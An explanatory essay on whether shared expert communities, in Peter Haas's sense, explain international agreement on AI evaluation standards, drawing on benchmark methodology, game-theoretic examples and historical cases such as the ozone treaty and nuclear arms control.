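# How shared expert communities affect international cooperation on AI evaluation standards

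## What is an epistemic community, and what is an AI evaluation standard?

An epistemic community is a network of experts, often from several countries, who agree about what causes a problem, what counts as evidence about it and what governments should do. Political scientists use the concept to help explain why states sometimes align their policies on technical matters, such as the ozone layer or nuclear arms control, where ministers cannot judge the facts themselves. An AI evaluation standard is an agreed rule or practice for designing, running or reporting tests of AI. Several governments now test advanced AI and compare their methods. How far a shared expert community explains what they agree on is unsettled, and the answer depends a good deal on how both terms are defined.

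AI institutes, which are government bodies with technical staff, do much of the testing. Examples include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or simply the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. According to Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), the main bodies that write formal technical standards for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes.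 CEN-CENELEC writes standards for Europe.

### Haas's definition

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard definition of an epistemic community in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). He described a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need there. They may come from different disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. They are a community because they share four things.

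Members of an epistemic community share values, which Haas called normative and principled beliefs. These are the reasons they think the problem is worth acting on. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for an international body to oversee how organisations contain AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. The signatories argued that industry's voluntary commitments were not enough, according to the news agency Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). It is easy to infer from the letter that they put public safety ahead of a developer's freedom to test as it likes.

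Members of an epistemic community share causal beliefs about what produces a problem, and so about which policies would reduce it. Some AI testers write theirs down as a "risk model", a theory of how the thing a test measures could lead to harm. For example, they might believe that an AI model able to find software flaws unaided would let unskilled criminals attack hospitals. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that, as of February 2026, whether evaluations should use risk models at all was still an open question among Network members and industry. Evidently, not every tester thinks a causal belief must be stated before a test.

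Members of an epistemic community share notions of validity, which are their criteria for weighing evidence. The same AISI post gives representative examples for AI: testers should specify in advance what they are evaluating for, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the tests, and report the uncertainty of their results. In Haas's account, the group sets these criteria for itself, and outsiders may be unable to apply them. Haas stated explicitly that epistemic communities supply consensual knowledge, which is not necessarily true.

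Finally, they share a policy enterprise, a set of practices that members direct at the problem, presumably because they believe this will improve human welfare. The Network's guidance for outside testers, published in July 2026, may be an example. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives its purpose as supporting those testers and, through them, the "trusted adoption" of AI. The signatories of the October letter have a rather different aim, since they want containment and compulsory oversight. The people behind the two efforts might form one community, or two, or none. Haas's definition requires the same people to share all four things, so finding each one in a different group does very little to show that an epistemic community exists.

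### How such a community differs from other groups

Haas treats economists as a profession rather than an epistemic community because they share training, methods and a body of settled knowledge, but no common view of what policy is for. He would count a subgroup such as the Keynesians if its members contributed systematically to projects that reflected their own views. By the same reasoning, machine-learning researchers are a profession, and a community concerned with AI risk would include at most some of them, perhaps along with people from outside the profession.

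Interest groups share goals but not an understanding of cause and effect. Haas proposed distinguishing them from epistemic communities by their behaviour. If evidence undermined an epistemic community's causal beliefs, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the dispute over whaling, he classed the cetologists (zoologists who study whales) as an epistemic community, and both the whaling industry's managers and the environmentalists who lobbied against them as interest groups.

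This test is hard to apply to AI because we rarely see a group at the moment its beliefs fail. Two letters of 31 March 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Both comment on a draft guide to testing language models from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. Civil rights and civil society organisations signed the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) came from researchers who had been studying the reliability of AI agents and wanted to pass on their findings. The letterheads suggest that the first group is an interest group and the second a set of experts, but they don't show which would drop a claim that turned out to be wrong.

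The line between an epistemic community and an advocacy coalition is even less clear. An advocacy coalition is an alliance of officials, campaigners, researchers and others who push for the same policy. Haas counted such coalitions among the many kinds of policy network that political scientists had described, and complained that most of the writing on these networks neither identified the participants' common causal beliefs nor measured their influence. Coalition members can share beliefs too, but they do not need recognised expertise or a common standard of evidence that could prove them wrong. An epistemic community could easily be part of a larger coalition.

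Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from bureaucracies, which matters for AI because many of the testers work for governments. He thought bureaucracies act largely to preserve their missions and budgets. An expert who takes a government post can remain a member of an epistemic community and use the office to advance the community's aims. But employing experts does not by itself make an AI institute an epistemic community.

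To identify members of an epistemic community, Haas recommended looking for names that recur on delegation lists and among the drafters of background reports, then reading those people's early publications and testimony to see whether their beliefs match.

### What happens in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. Methods include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

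GPQA-Diamond is a small, well-known benchmark of 198 science questions, each with four possible answers. To run it, a tester has to write the instruction that accompanies every question and choose a "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers. Popular software packages differ on both, according to *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests. One package includes an instruction to think step by step, while another only requests a letter. Default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried various combinations on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

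On a test of 198 questions, the gap between scores of 74% and 80% is about 12 answers, which could be due to chance. For a score of 77%, the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 0.03. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 71% to 83%, which includes both scores. Epoch AI also judged the differences statistically insignificant, and saw variation of this size even when it changed nothing between runs.

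NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on exactly these 198 questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of questions like them. The simple formula is valid for generalised accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and luck in choosing them plays no part. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so two honest testers with the same data could disagree about whether one model beat the other if they were measuring different kinds of accuracy.

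Choosing the prompt is part of capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. A tester who does too little of this underrates the model, but too much tuning on the same questions produces a prompt that works only on those questions. The Network's guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), therefore suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and taking the final score from the other 20–30%, which the tester should not have looked at during tuning. This rule of thumb makes the final score less precise on a small benchmark. GPQA-Diamond would have at most 60 questions left for the final score, and the margin of error would grow from six points to about eleven.

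### Why competent testers get different results

A six-point gap on a science quiz would matter little to a government, but the gaps are wider in tests of AI agents, which work through long tasks using tools. The tester must also choose a scaffold, the software that supplies the tools and runs the model step by step. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

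The tester then has to decide how much computing a model may use before the test stops. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, one recent model's horizon was around 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and around four hours with 50 million. Both figures are valid, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting ability as a function of the computing budget instead of as a single number. A larger budget does not always help. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, AISI found that every model's performance levelled off within its usual allowance.

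Some discrepancies are faults that testers can fix by comparing notes. For example, when Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies, some companies returned empty or cut-off answers, which lowered the scores. Differences in budget, however, often reflect differences in purpose. A tester worried about the worst a model could do will use a larger budget than one who wants to know how it performs in an ordinary office. The Network's consensus of February 2026 allows for both.

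A precise and repeatable score can also measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well the model copes with larger numbers. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles introducing benchmarks, all from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of those that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition, as with "harmlessness". If testers in two countries mean different things by "harmless", using identical software will not resolve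 the disagreement.

### Degrees of agreement

A government that announces an international agreement on AI testing could mean any of the following, in rough order of commitment.

- Shared vocabulary: testers use the same words for the same things. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on measuring AI's real-world effects, takes its definition of quantitative measurement from an ISO/IEC document. Even this degree is incomplete. NAAIMES uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks, and notes that others call that a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity.
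- Joint tests: institutes from several states carry out a test together. Adan and colleagues count three published exercises by Network members. One covered safeguards in languages from Cantonese to Telugu (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026)). Another tried out AI agents on fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026)), with more interest in the methods than in the scores.
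- Published best practice: states put their names to written advice that nobody has to follow. The Network's July 2026 guidance is of this kind. It builds on a voluntary national text, the NIST draft that drew the two letters, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.
- Formal standards: a standards body adopts a text through its own committees. These are mostly voluntary as well, and slow. Fort notes that revisions typically come every five years, an awkward interval for AI. NIST is trying to speed up the first step with "zero drafts", thorough preliminary texts that it will submit to the standards process.
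- Recognition of each other's results: one state accepts another's test in place of its own, as the EU and the United States do with many inspections of medicine factories. For AI this would be a large concession, because accepting a score means accepting the other side's choice of prompt, scaffold and budget.
- Binding law: states oblige developers to test. The EU's AI Act does this for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code, as NAAIMES points out, requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. A voluntary standard can also become binding if a law refers to it, and CEN-CENELEC is writing standards to support the Act.

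States do not move through these six degrees of agreement in order. The EU passed its law two years before the Network had any best practice to publish. The United States belongs to the Network but is not on the list of participants in the joint test of AI agents. Experts might also matter a great deal for vocabulary and very little for law, where more money and sovereignty are at stake. "Agreement" below therefore always refers to one of these six degrees.

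## How could shared expert beliefs lead states to agree?

Haas argued that experts can bring governments to similar policies by changing what those governments believe their interests to be. He named uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation as the three main dynamics. Officials face a problem they don't understand, experts interpret it for them, and some of those experts take posts from which they can keep doing so. States then revise their view of their interests, and their policies converge. The process can fail at any step, so evidence that officials were uncertain and that their states later agreed would leave most of the theory untested.

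### The causal chain

Haas thought states face uncertainty because they depend on one another's choices and because nobody can fully estimate the consequences of their actions. An official deciding how thoroughly developers must test their AI models doesn't know whether other states will be as demanding, or how much harm a badly tested model would do. Haas quoted the social theorist Jon Elster's observation that decision makers can generally list the possible outcomes but can't attach probabilities to them. Haas thought uncertainty also makes it harder for leaders to identify their allies, because they can't tell who would gain from a policy. Officials don't always notice how little they understand, and they often ask for help only after a crisis. Sometimes experts set off the crisis themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the news.

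Officials then need an account of how some process works and what would follow from interfering with it, rather than raw data or guesses about other governments' intentions. A score of 77% on a set of hacking tasks means little to a minister until someone explains whether a model with that score could help a gang shut down a hospital. Experts may tell the minister where the country's interest lies, or point out which features of the problem matter and let her work it out. They can also dismiss some options as unworkable, which gives them a good deal of influence even though the choice is hers. Haas recognized that some officials consult experts to get support for a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone share the blame if it fails, while others want a reason to wait.

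Advice has more lasting effects if the advisers hold jobs in ministries, regulators and the secretariats of international organisations. The number of such jobs has grown greatly. By Haas's figures, 70 independent countries had about 850 ministries around 1950, and 140 countries had 2,500 by 1975, a rise from roughly 12 per country to nearly 18. But holding these jobs does not guarantee influence. Haas reported that studies of American science policy had found only slight and passing effects from scientists, and that early research on technical cooperation had found governments no more willing to give up autonomy on technical matters than on security. These findings are awkward for his theory, and he responded by looking for changes in how officials reason, which the older studies had mostly ignored.

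In the last step, officials who have accepted the experts' account pursue new interests and may then persuade their counterparts abroad. An epistemic community therefore doesn't need members in every country. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits a purely American one with a key role in creating the international practice of nuclear arms control. Shared beliefs don't always lead to agreement, even when every step holds, because experts must also believe that states need to act together. In the case of international commodity arrangements, which Haas mentions briefly, new knowledge led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate collapsed.

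### How an idea travels

Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, describe the same process by following a policy idea through four stages. Experts devise the idea (innovation), it spreads between countries (diffusion), governments choose it over others (selection), and it survives through the institutions the experts helped build (persistence).

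The theory is easiest to confuse with others at the diffusion stage. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of research on how policies spread, sorts the mechanisms into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, define the last three. In learning, policymakers respond to a policy's success or failure elsewhere; in competition, to the policies of places with which they compete for resources; and in emulation, to how appropriate a policy seems. Suppose that Canada copied a British test for hacking ability. Canadian officials might have seen the test identify a dangerous model, feared losing investment to Britain, wanted to look responsible, or given in to a threat. The Canadian test could be identical in all four cases. Only learning closely resembles what Haas had in mind, although experts might also help to decide what looks responsible.

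The theories are easier to tell apart by looking at whether cooperation lasts. Haas expected it to continue even after the balance of power that once supported it had shifted. If a testing agreement survived a change in which state was strongest, it would be hard to explain by power alone. Habit could produce the same result, though, because a rule can remain in place after people stop holding the belief that led to it. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, suggests that once a community is well established inside a bureaucracy, officials may adopt its ideas without thinking about them.

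### When experts tend to have influence

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) collects the conditions under which about a dozen earlier works found experts to be persuasive. Experts are more persuasive, for example, when an issue is new or complex, when it is politically prominent as well as uncertain, and when decision makers are unhappy with their past policies. They also need access to all the important decision makers. They influence the terms of the initial debate more than the final decision, and technical stages of policymaking more than broad political beliefs.

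Experts also have more influence on states when they share high professional standards and status, and when competing networks are less united or less sure of their aims. Respected quantitative data are more persuasive than subjective judgments. Experts on natural systems, such as the atmosphere, gain influence more easily than experts on social systems. Any expert group's goals should be compatible with the norms of existing institutions.

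AI testing meets some of these conditions but not others. The subject is new and testers produce plenty of numbers, but officials have reason to doubt those numbers because so few benchmark papers offer evidence of construct validity. The harm a model does also depends on how people use it, so the problem is at least partly social. It would be unwise to predict expert influence by counting how many conditions are met, because there are about ten, and anyone explaining a failure afterwards can nearly always find one that was missing. The list is more useful to researchers who state in advance where they expect influence to appear.

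Cross doubts that uncertainty, the most famous condition, can explain why experts succeed at some times and fail at others, since she regards it as a nearly constant feature of international politics. A crisis may lead officials to consult experts without making the officials any more likely to take their advice. She proposes looking at the community's cohesion, measured by its members' selection and training, the frequency and quality of their meetings, their professional norms, and their common culture. One of her examples is the senior military officers who represent their countries in the EU. When their governments send instructions that conflict with an existing consensus, the officers often skip the meeting and send deputies to read the instructions out.

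Cross hypothesizes that more cohesive expert communities have more influence, but this will be difficult to test. The EU's officers, for example, come from states with closely related interests, which might explain both why the officers get on and why their governments agree.

Scholars also disagree about whether leaders listen to experts on the most important questions. According to Cross, Ronald Krebs, a critic of the theory, argues that experts may dominate decisions on technical matters but seldom shape leaders' views on the basic issues of international relations. She replies that many experts work inside governments, where access is not a problem, but this doesn't show that leaders listen to them on those basic issues. If Krebs is right, we should expect AI testers to have more say over prompts and scoring than over whether a state delays its leading developer's newest model.

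### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose how strictly to test AI models before release. Strict testing costs money and delays products. Lax testing lets a state's developers reach the market first, which hurts developers in a stricter state. The following payoffs are invented, and a higher number is better.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
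| **A is lax** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. A therefore does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both end up with 2, when they could have had 3 if both had been strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be strict doesn't solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

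Now suppose that experts convince both governments that a state which tests laxly will bear an expected loss, L, equal to the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. If lax testing adds a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that would reduce the state's payoff by 150, then L is 1.5. Against a strict state, laxness now yields 4 − L and strictness still yields 3. Against a lax state, laxness yields 2 − L and strictness still yields 1. Strictness is better in both cases if L is greater than 1.

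Once L exceeds 1, self-interest will lead each state to test strictly, even without a treaty or trust in the other. Any agreement they sign will record what they would have done anyway. The calculation depends only on what the governments believe, so the states will converge even if the experts have overestimated the danger. An official who can list the possible accidents but not their probabilities, as in Elster's remark, cannot tell whether L exceeds 1, and experts could help with that.

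Many of the harms from AI would cross borders, however. Suppose that half of the loss from a state's laxness falls on the other state, perhaps because criminals use A's models to attack B's banks. A lax state then bears only L/2 of the harm it causes. It also suffers any harm that comes from abroad, but its own tests can't change that harm, so it doesn't affect the state's choice. Since laxness gains the state 1, strictness is better only if L is greater than 2. More generally, a state that bears a share s of the loss will be strict if L exceeds 1/s. With a quarter of the loss at home, the threshold would be 4.

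Agreement among experts is not enough in this situation. If L is 1.5 and half of it crosses the border, both governments can accept everything the experts tell them and still test laxly. Each then gets 2 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.5, whereas mutual strictness would have given it 3. Further evidence might help if it showed that the total harm is larger or that more of it falls at home. Otherwise the states need an enforceable agreement. Experts could design tests that reveal cheating, but someone else would have to impose the penalty.

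The results are worse if the experts persuade only one government. Suppose A believes that L is 2, with all of the loss at home, while B believes it is zero. A tests strictly, B tests laxly, and B's developers take the market. A gets 1, which by its own estimate is still better than the 0 (2 − 2) it would get from testing laxly. But A's developers will complain that foreigners are exploiting their caution, and the government may not keep testing strictly for long. If the experts are right, B will get 2 instead of the 4 it expects, when it could have had 3 by testing strictly. A strong expert community in one country may therefore achieve very little unless the same beliefs also persuade the other government.

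Some decisions about testing have a different structure. Suppose the two states are choosing between two equally good ways of scoring a test. Each gets 3 if they choose the same method and nothing if they choose different ones, so neither has any reason to cheat. Experts need only supply a common point, meaning one method that each state expects the other to use, and don't need to change anyone's mind about danger. Haas listed finding such points among the things epistemic communities do for negotiators. But a large company, a powerful state or a coin toss could also settle the choice. Shared vocabulary and scoring rules will often be choices of this kind, so agreement on them is weak evidence that anyone shares a causal belief about AI risk.

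### Power, bargaining, business and chosen experts

Coordination is harder when each state prefers its own method. Suppose that A gets 4 and B gets 3 if both use A's method, A gets 3 and B gets 4 if both use B's, and each still gets nothing if they use different methods. Both want a common standard, but they disagree about which. The political scientist Stephen Krasner found conflicts like this in the history of international telecommunications and satellite rules, and argued that relative power decided them. A powerful state may be able to change the payoffs, decide who takes part, or set the rules of the negotiation. On this view, experts can explain why a common AI test would be useful, but a powerful state such as the United States would still decide whose test to use. Haas conceded much of this, writing that the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow the preferences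 of expert networks.

James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar who had spent three years on the US delegation to the United Nations law of the sea talks, makes the most developed criticism. In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (1992), he argues that analysts treat cooperation as something that either happens or doesn't, and so neglect who gets what and whether a better deal was available. He also objects to treating knowledge and power as competing explanations when negotiators use both at once. In his account, an epistemic community is a natural coalition of "believers" who mainly want to grow until they can get their policy adopted. They do this by changing what negotiators see as the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal.

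For example, suppose that state A will accept a testing period of at most 30 days before a model's release, and state B will not sign for less than 60, so there is no zone of possible agreement. Experts then convince A that short tests miss dangerous abilities, and A's limit rises to 90 days. The two states can now agree on any period from 60 to 90 days. The exact length could be worth a lot of money to a developer, and it depends on other things, such as how badly each side would do without an agreement. Sebenius found that the epistemic communities approach had practically no theory of bargaining to explain how states settle on one deal within such a range.

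Sebenius had some experimental support. Many experienced public- and private-sector negotiators from a range of countries acted out a deal between a Middle Eastern state and a multinational company. Each side had confidential instructions that fixed what it valued. Although these interests were the same every time, the deals spread widely across the zone of possible agreement. The experiment didn't involve expert communities, but it suggests that even perfect consensus among experts would leave the terms of an agreement open. Sebenius also criticizes games with known payoffs, because real negotiators have to discover the payoffs. This criticism applies to the table above, which shows how a belief could change a choice but not how anyone would arrive at a value for L. He credits Haas's approach with taking perceptions and learning seriously.

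Commercial interest could also produce agreement without any shared belief about danger. A developer that sells in both A and B would rather pass one test than two, and may lobby for a common standard just to save money. Cross cites research by John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos which found that companies such as Microsoft, Motorola and Boeing have shaped rules that international bodies then imposed on states. If firms push for a common AI test, it will probably be cheap for them to pass or difficult for their rivals. Experts might support the same test for better reasons, and it would then be hard to tell whether shared expert beliefs or commercial interest led the states to agree.

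The rival explanation that worries researchers most is probably that governments choose experts who already agree with them. Dunlop contrasts communities that form independently among researchers with "governmental" ones, whose members officials pick, sometimes to justify a decision already made. Her examples include the Delors Committee, which European leaders appointed to work out how to create a monetary union after they had decided to have one. The committee's beliefs would have been a very good predictor of the policy, even though they did not produce the goal of monetary union. They may still have had a large effect on the union's design.

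Dunlop distinguishes experts' influence over means from their influence over ends. For example, a government could decide for its own reasons to join an international testing scheme, then let experts choose the methods. Haas thought that even when officials had called in experts for political reasons, the experts might still move policy in a direction the officials had not intended. Dunlop found something similar in her research on growth hormones in farming. The European Commission's dealings with its experts were calculated at first, but persuasion became more important later.

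### Telling prediction from causation

If researchers found that states whose experts share beliefs about AI risk sign more agreements on testing, a diplomat could use that finding to guess which states will sign next. But the finding would not show that the shared beliefs caused the agreements. The beliefs were a cause only if the states would have agreed less, later or on different terms had their experts not shared them.

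Haas called his procedure for showing that experts influenced a decision "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the community's members and their beliefs, traces what they did, and looks for effects on decision makers at several points in time. She then identifies credible alternatives that the experts' influence ruled out, and considers what else could explain the decision. Haas recommended comparing countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing periods before, during and after its activity. He also said that beliefs are easier to establish in fields that use many equations and models, because researchers can check whether the same variables appear. Researchers could compare AI testers' risk models in this way, where testers have written them down.

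Reverse causation is a serious problem, because governments may decide to cooperate first and then pay for the meetings and joint tests through which their experts come to agree. This could easily happen in the Network, since its institutes are government bodies. If the experts published the same views before their governments arranged any cooperation, the cooperation can't have created those views. Even then, governments may have influenced the views, because experts sometimes anticipate what officials want. Dunlop warns that a group may have adjusted its position to gain access to decision makers well before the group appears in the political record.

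A shared shock could also mislead researchers about the experts' influence. Suppose a new AI model breaks into several banks, and experts and ministers in every capital become alarmed in the same week. Beliefs and policies would then change together even if no minister had spoken to an expert. To allow for this, a researcher could compare states that had well-placed experts with states that did not. Suppose 20% of each group required testing before the shock, and afterwards 60% of the first group and 50% of the second did. The second group's 30-point rise estimates what the shock would have done anyway, so only the remaining 10 points of the first group's 40-point rise might be due to the experts.

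Even this estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have reacted alike. That is doubtful, because governments already worried about AI are more likely to hire people who study its risks. The sample is also small. The Network's ten members form 45 pairs, but each member belongs to nine of them, so one change of government in Washington could affect a fifth of the data. A study of members alone also could not show the effect of membership.

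With so few states to compare, researchers rely heavily on process tracing, which means checking within a single case whether each step of the supposed chain left evidence. A minister's thanks to scientists when she signs an agreement are nearly worthless as evidence, because she would thank them whether or not they had any effect. An internal memo in which she drops her previous position and gives the experts' reasons, against the wishes of her own country's developers, would be much harder to explain without the experts' influence. The table suggests what a researcher might look for in the case of a common AI test.

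| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Expert persuasion | Officials change position after contact with the experts, and give the same reasons in private as in public |
| Power | The terms match the strongest state's existing practice, and other states follow when it changes course |
| Bargaining | The terms vary with what each side could get without a deal, or with concessions on unrelated issues |
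| Commercial interest | Developers ask for the common test before officials do, and drop their support if it becomes expensive |
| Chosen experts | Officials settle the policy before making appointments, and pass over qualified people who disagree |
| Shared shock | States with no links to the community change policy as quickly and as far as the others |

More than one explanation in the table may be true. Experts could persuade both governments that a test is necessary, developers could determine which test is affordable, and the stronger state could get its way on the details.

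Whether experts appear to succeed also depends on what researchers measure. Dunlop argues that researchers should measure what decision makers learn from experts, and regards international coordination as an extreme case of influence that few expert communities will achieve. If a study counted only signed agreements, it would record no effect for the experts in state A who convinced only their own government, but state B's continued lax testing would go unnoticed in a study that counted only changed minds. To find out whether shared beliefs lead states to agree, researchers need to measure both separately in each state.

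## Did expert communities predict agreement in earlier fields?

Experts in each field shared an understanding of the problem before governments agreed to limit anti-missile defences in 1972 and ozone-destroying gases in 1987, and each treaty reflects that understanding. In whaling, space debris and health policy, experts often got much less than they wanted. In commodity trade, the experts' conclusions gave governments a reason not to cooperate. Political scientists have written far more about agreements than about disappointments, so it is hard to say how well expert consensus predicts agreement. The old cases are more useful for showing what other conditions agreement required.

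### Pollution in the Mediterranean and the ozone layer

Haas based much of his theory on the Mediterranean, where states with sharply different interests agreed in the mid-1970s to act together against pollution. In a 1989 study, he argued that ecologists and marine scientists had steered their governments towards tighter controls. But the states had already set up a regime (a set of shared rules and institutions), which gave the scientists influence that they used to strengthen it. In *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes*, Haas cites this work to support the general point that regimes brought in new groups with their own causal beliefs.

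Expert influence in the Mediterranean therefore resulted partly from agreement. It may help explain why states complied and later went further, but it is less useful for explaining why they signed, since visible pollution could explain that about as well. The group's boundaries were also unclear. Haas records that several groups of natural scientists allied themselves with the ecologists but shared only some of their beliefs.

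In the ozone case, the scientific claim came well before the treaty. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone there. A British team reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and in June 1990, 93 countries agreed to ban them.

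Haas, in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), reconstructed the negotiations over CFC controls from official files and more than 35 interviews. He concluded that a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials affected the timing and strictness of the controls. Its members persuaded some people directly and took over some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Their most important success was with the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Once both supported controls, other governments and firms had reasons to follow, whether or not anyone had persuaded them. A researcher who counted only the governments that the experts persuaded would therefore miss much of their effect.

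The science was still unsettled at the time. Most models left out many of the 240 or so known reactions in the stratosphere, and their results depended heavily on assumptions about future emissions. If CFC emissions grew by 2.5% a year instead of 1.2%, the projected harm to public health rose by 90%. In 1987 the UN Environment Programme held a meeting where scientists compared their models' predictions for various control strategies. This meeting is perhaps the closest parallel in the older cases to the AI institutes' joint tests.

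Haas defined the community broadly. A membership list based on his work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Molina, Rowland and scientists at NASA, but also Richard Benedick of the US State Department, who led the American negotiators. If the chief negotiator counts as a member, some of the community's influence on the American position follows from how the community was defined.

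*National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) explains much of the same history through costs and benefits. It classifies countries by how badly environmental damage threatens them and how much it would cost them to cut the pollution. It predicts that vulnerable countries with low costs will push for strict rules and that less vulnerable countries with high costs will resist. These predictions largely fitted governments' positions on ozone. They were less accurate on acid rain, where they fitted the countries that pushed for controls, but most of the others did very little.

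Interests and expert persuasion are hard to separate, though. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that vulnerability alone may not move a government to act, but that a scientifically informed perception of risk can. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered. In the game between states A and B, a government could move towards strictness either because scientists raised its estimate of L or because a cheap substitute for the polluting product lowered the gain from laxness.

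DuPont was looking for such a substitute. According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet, the company patented a process for making the leading alternative to CFCs in 1980 and applied for more than 20 related patents around the time of the Montreal Protocol. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that researchers frequently cite the protocol as one of the clearest examples of business influence on environmental negotiations. The patents alone can't explain the timing, because DuPont only began to support international limits in 1986, a year after the Antarctic discovery. Haas adds that corporate atmospheric scientists had stuck to their findings against their company's immediate interests. The most plausible reading is probably that the science created the pressure for controls and the substitute made them affordable.

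### Nuclear arms control and bank capital

American strategists in the 1950s and 1960s came to think that defences against nuclear missiles could make war more likely. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more, and in a crisis it might fire early for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. This is a causal belief in Haas's sense. It is counterintuitive because it implies leaving one's own cities undefended.

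Adler traces these ideas from American experts to the US government, which adopted them as the basis for negotiation, and then to the Soviet Union and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. He describes the expert community as a group of factions with enough in common to stand together against their rivals in the policy debate. If that much unity was enough for the ABM Treaty, a community can be influential without agreeing about everything.

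The obvious rival explanation is that both superpowers wanted to avoid an expensive competition in defences that might not work, and could have recognised the problem without theorists. Adler replies that nobody had experienced a nuclear war, so leaders had to base their expectations on abstract models, which the experts made. This is persuasive about the terms in which the two sides negotiated, but less so about whether they would have limited anti-missile systems without the experts. The treaty's later history is also ambiguous. It survived the collapse of the Soviet Union by about ten years, as one would expect from Haas's argument about persistence, but the United States withdrew in 2002, when it had little to fear from Russian competition and wanted defences against smaller states.

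In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas applied lessons from nuclear arms control to AI. He argued that organised expert communities can get arms control started, and that well-established norms can slow a weapon's spread. He was more pessimistic about safety because he expected many military AI systems to remain prone to accidents even with promises of "meaningful human control". The nuclear precedent gives some reason for optimism about what experts can do, but the ABM Treaty had only two parties and limited large installations that satellites could photograph. Military AI involves many more states, and software is easy to copy and hide.

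Bank regulation is a harder case for the theory, because states agreed on a technical standard without an epistemic community. *Between power and purpose* (Kapstein, 1992) describes how central bankers responded to the debt crisis of the early 1980s. They agreed that a run on one international bank could lead to a global catastrophe, but did not at first agree on what to do about it. They shared a causal belief but not a policy enterprise, and Kapstein does not claim that they were an epistemic community. They still arrived at a single international standard, the Basel Accord of 1988, which required banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money so that shareholders would take the first losses. Kapstein attributes the accord to the power and shared purpose of the United States and Britain.

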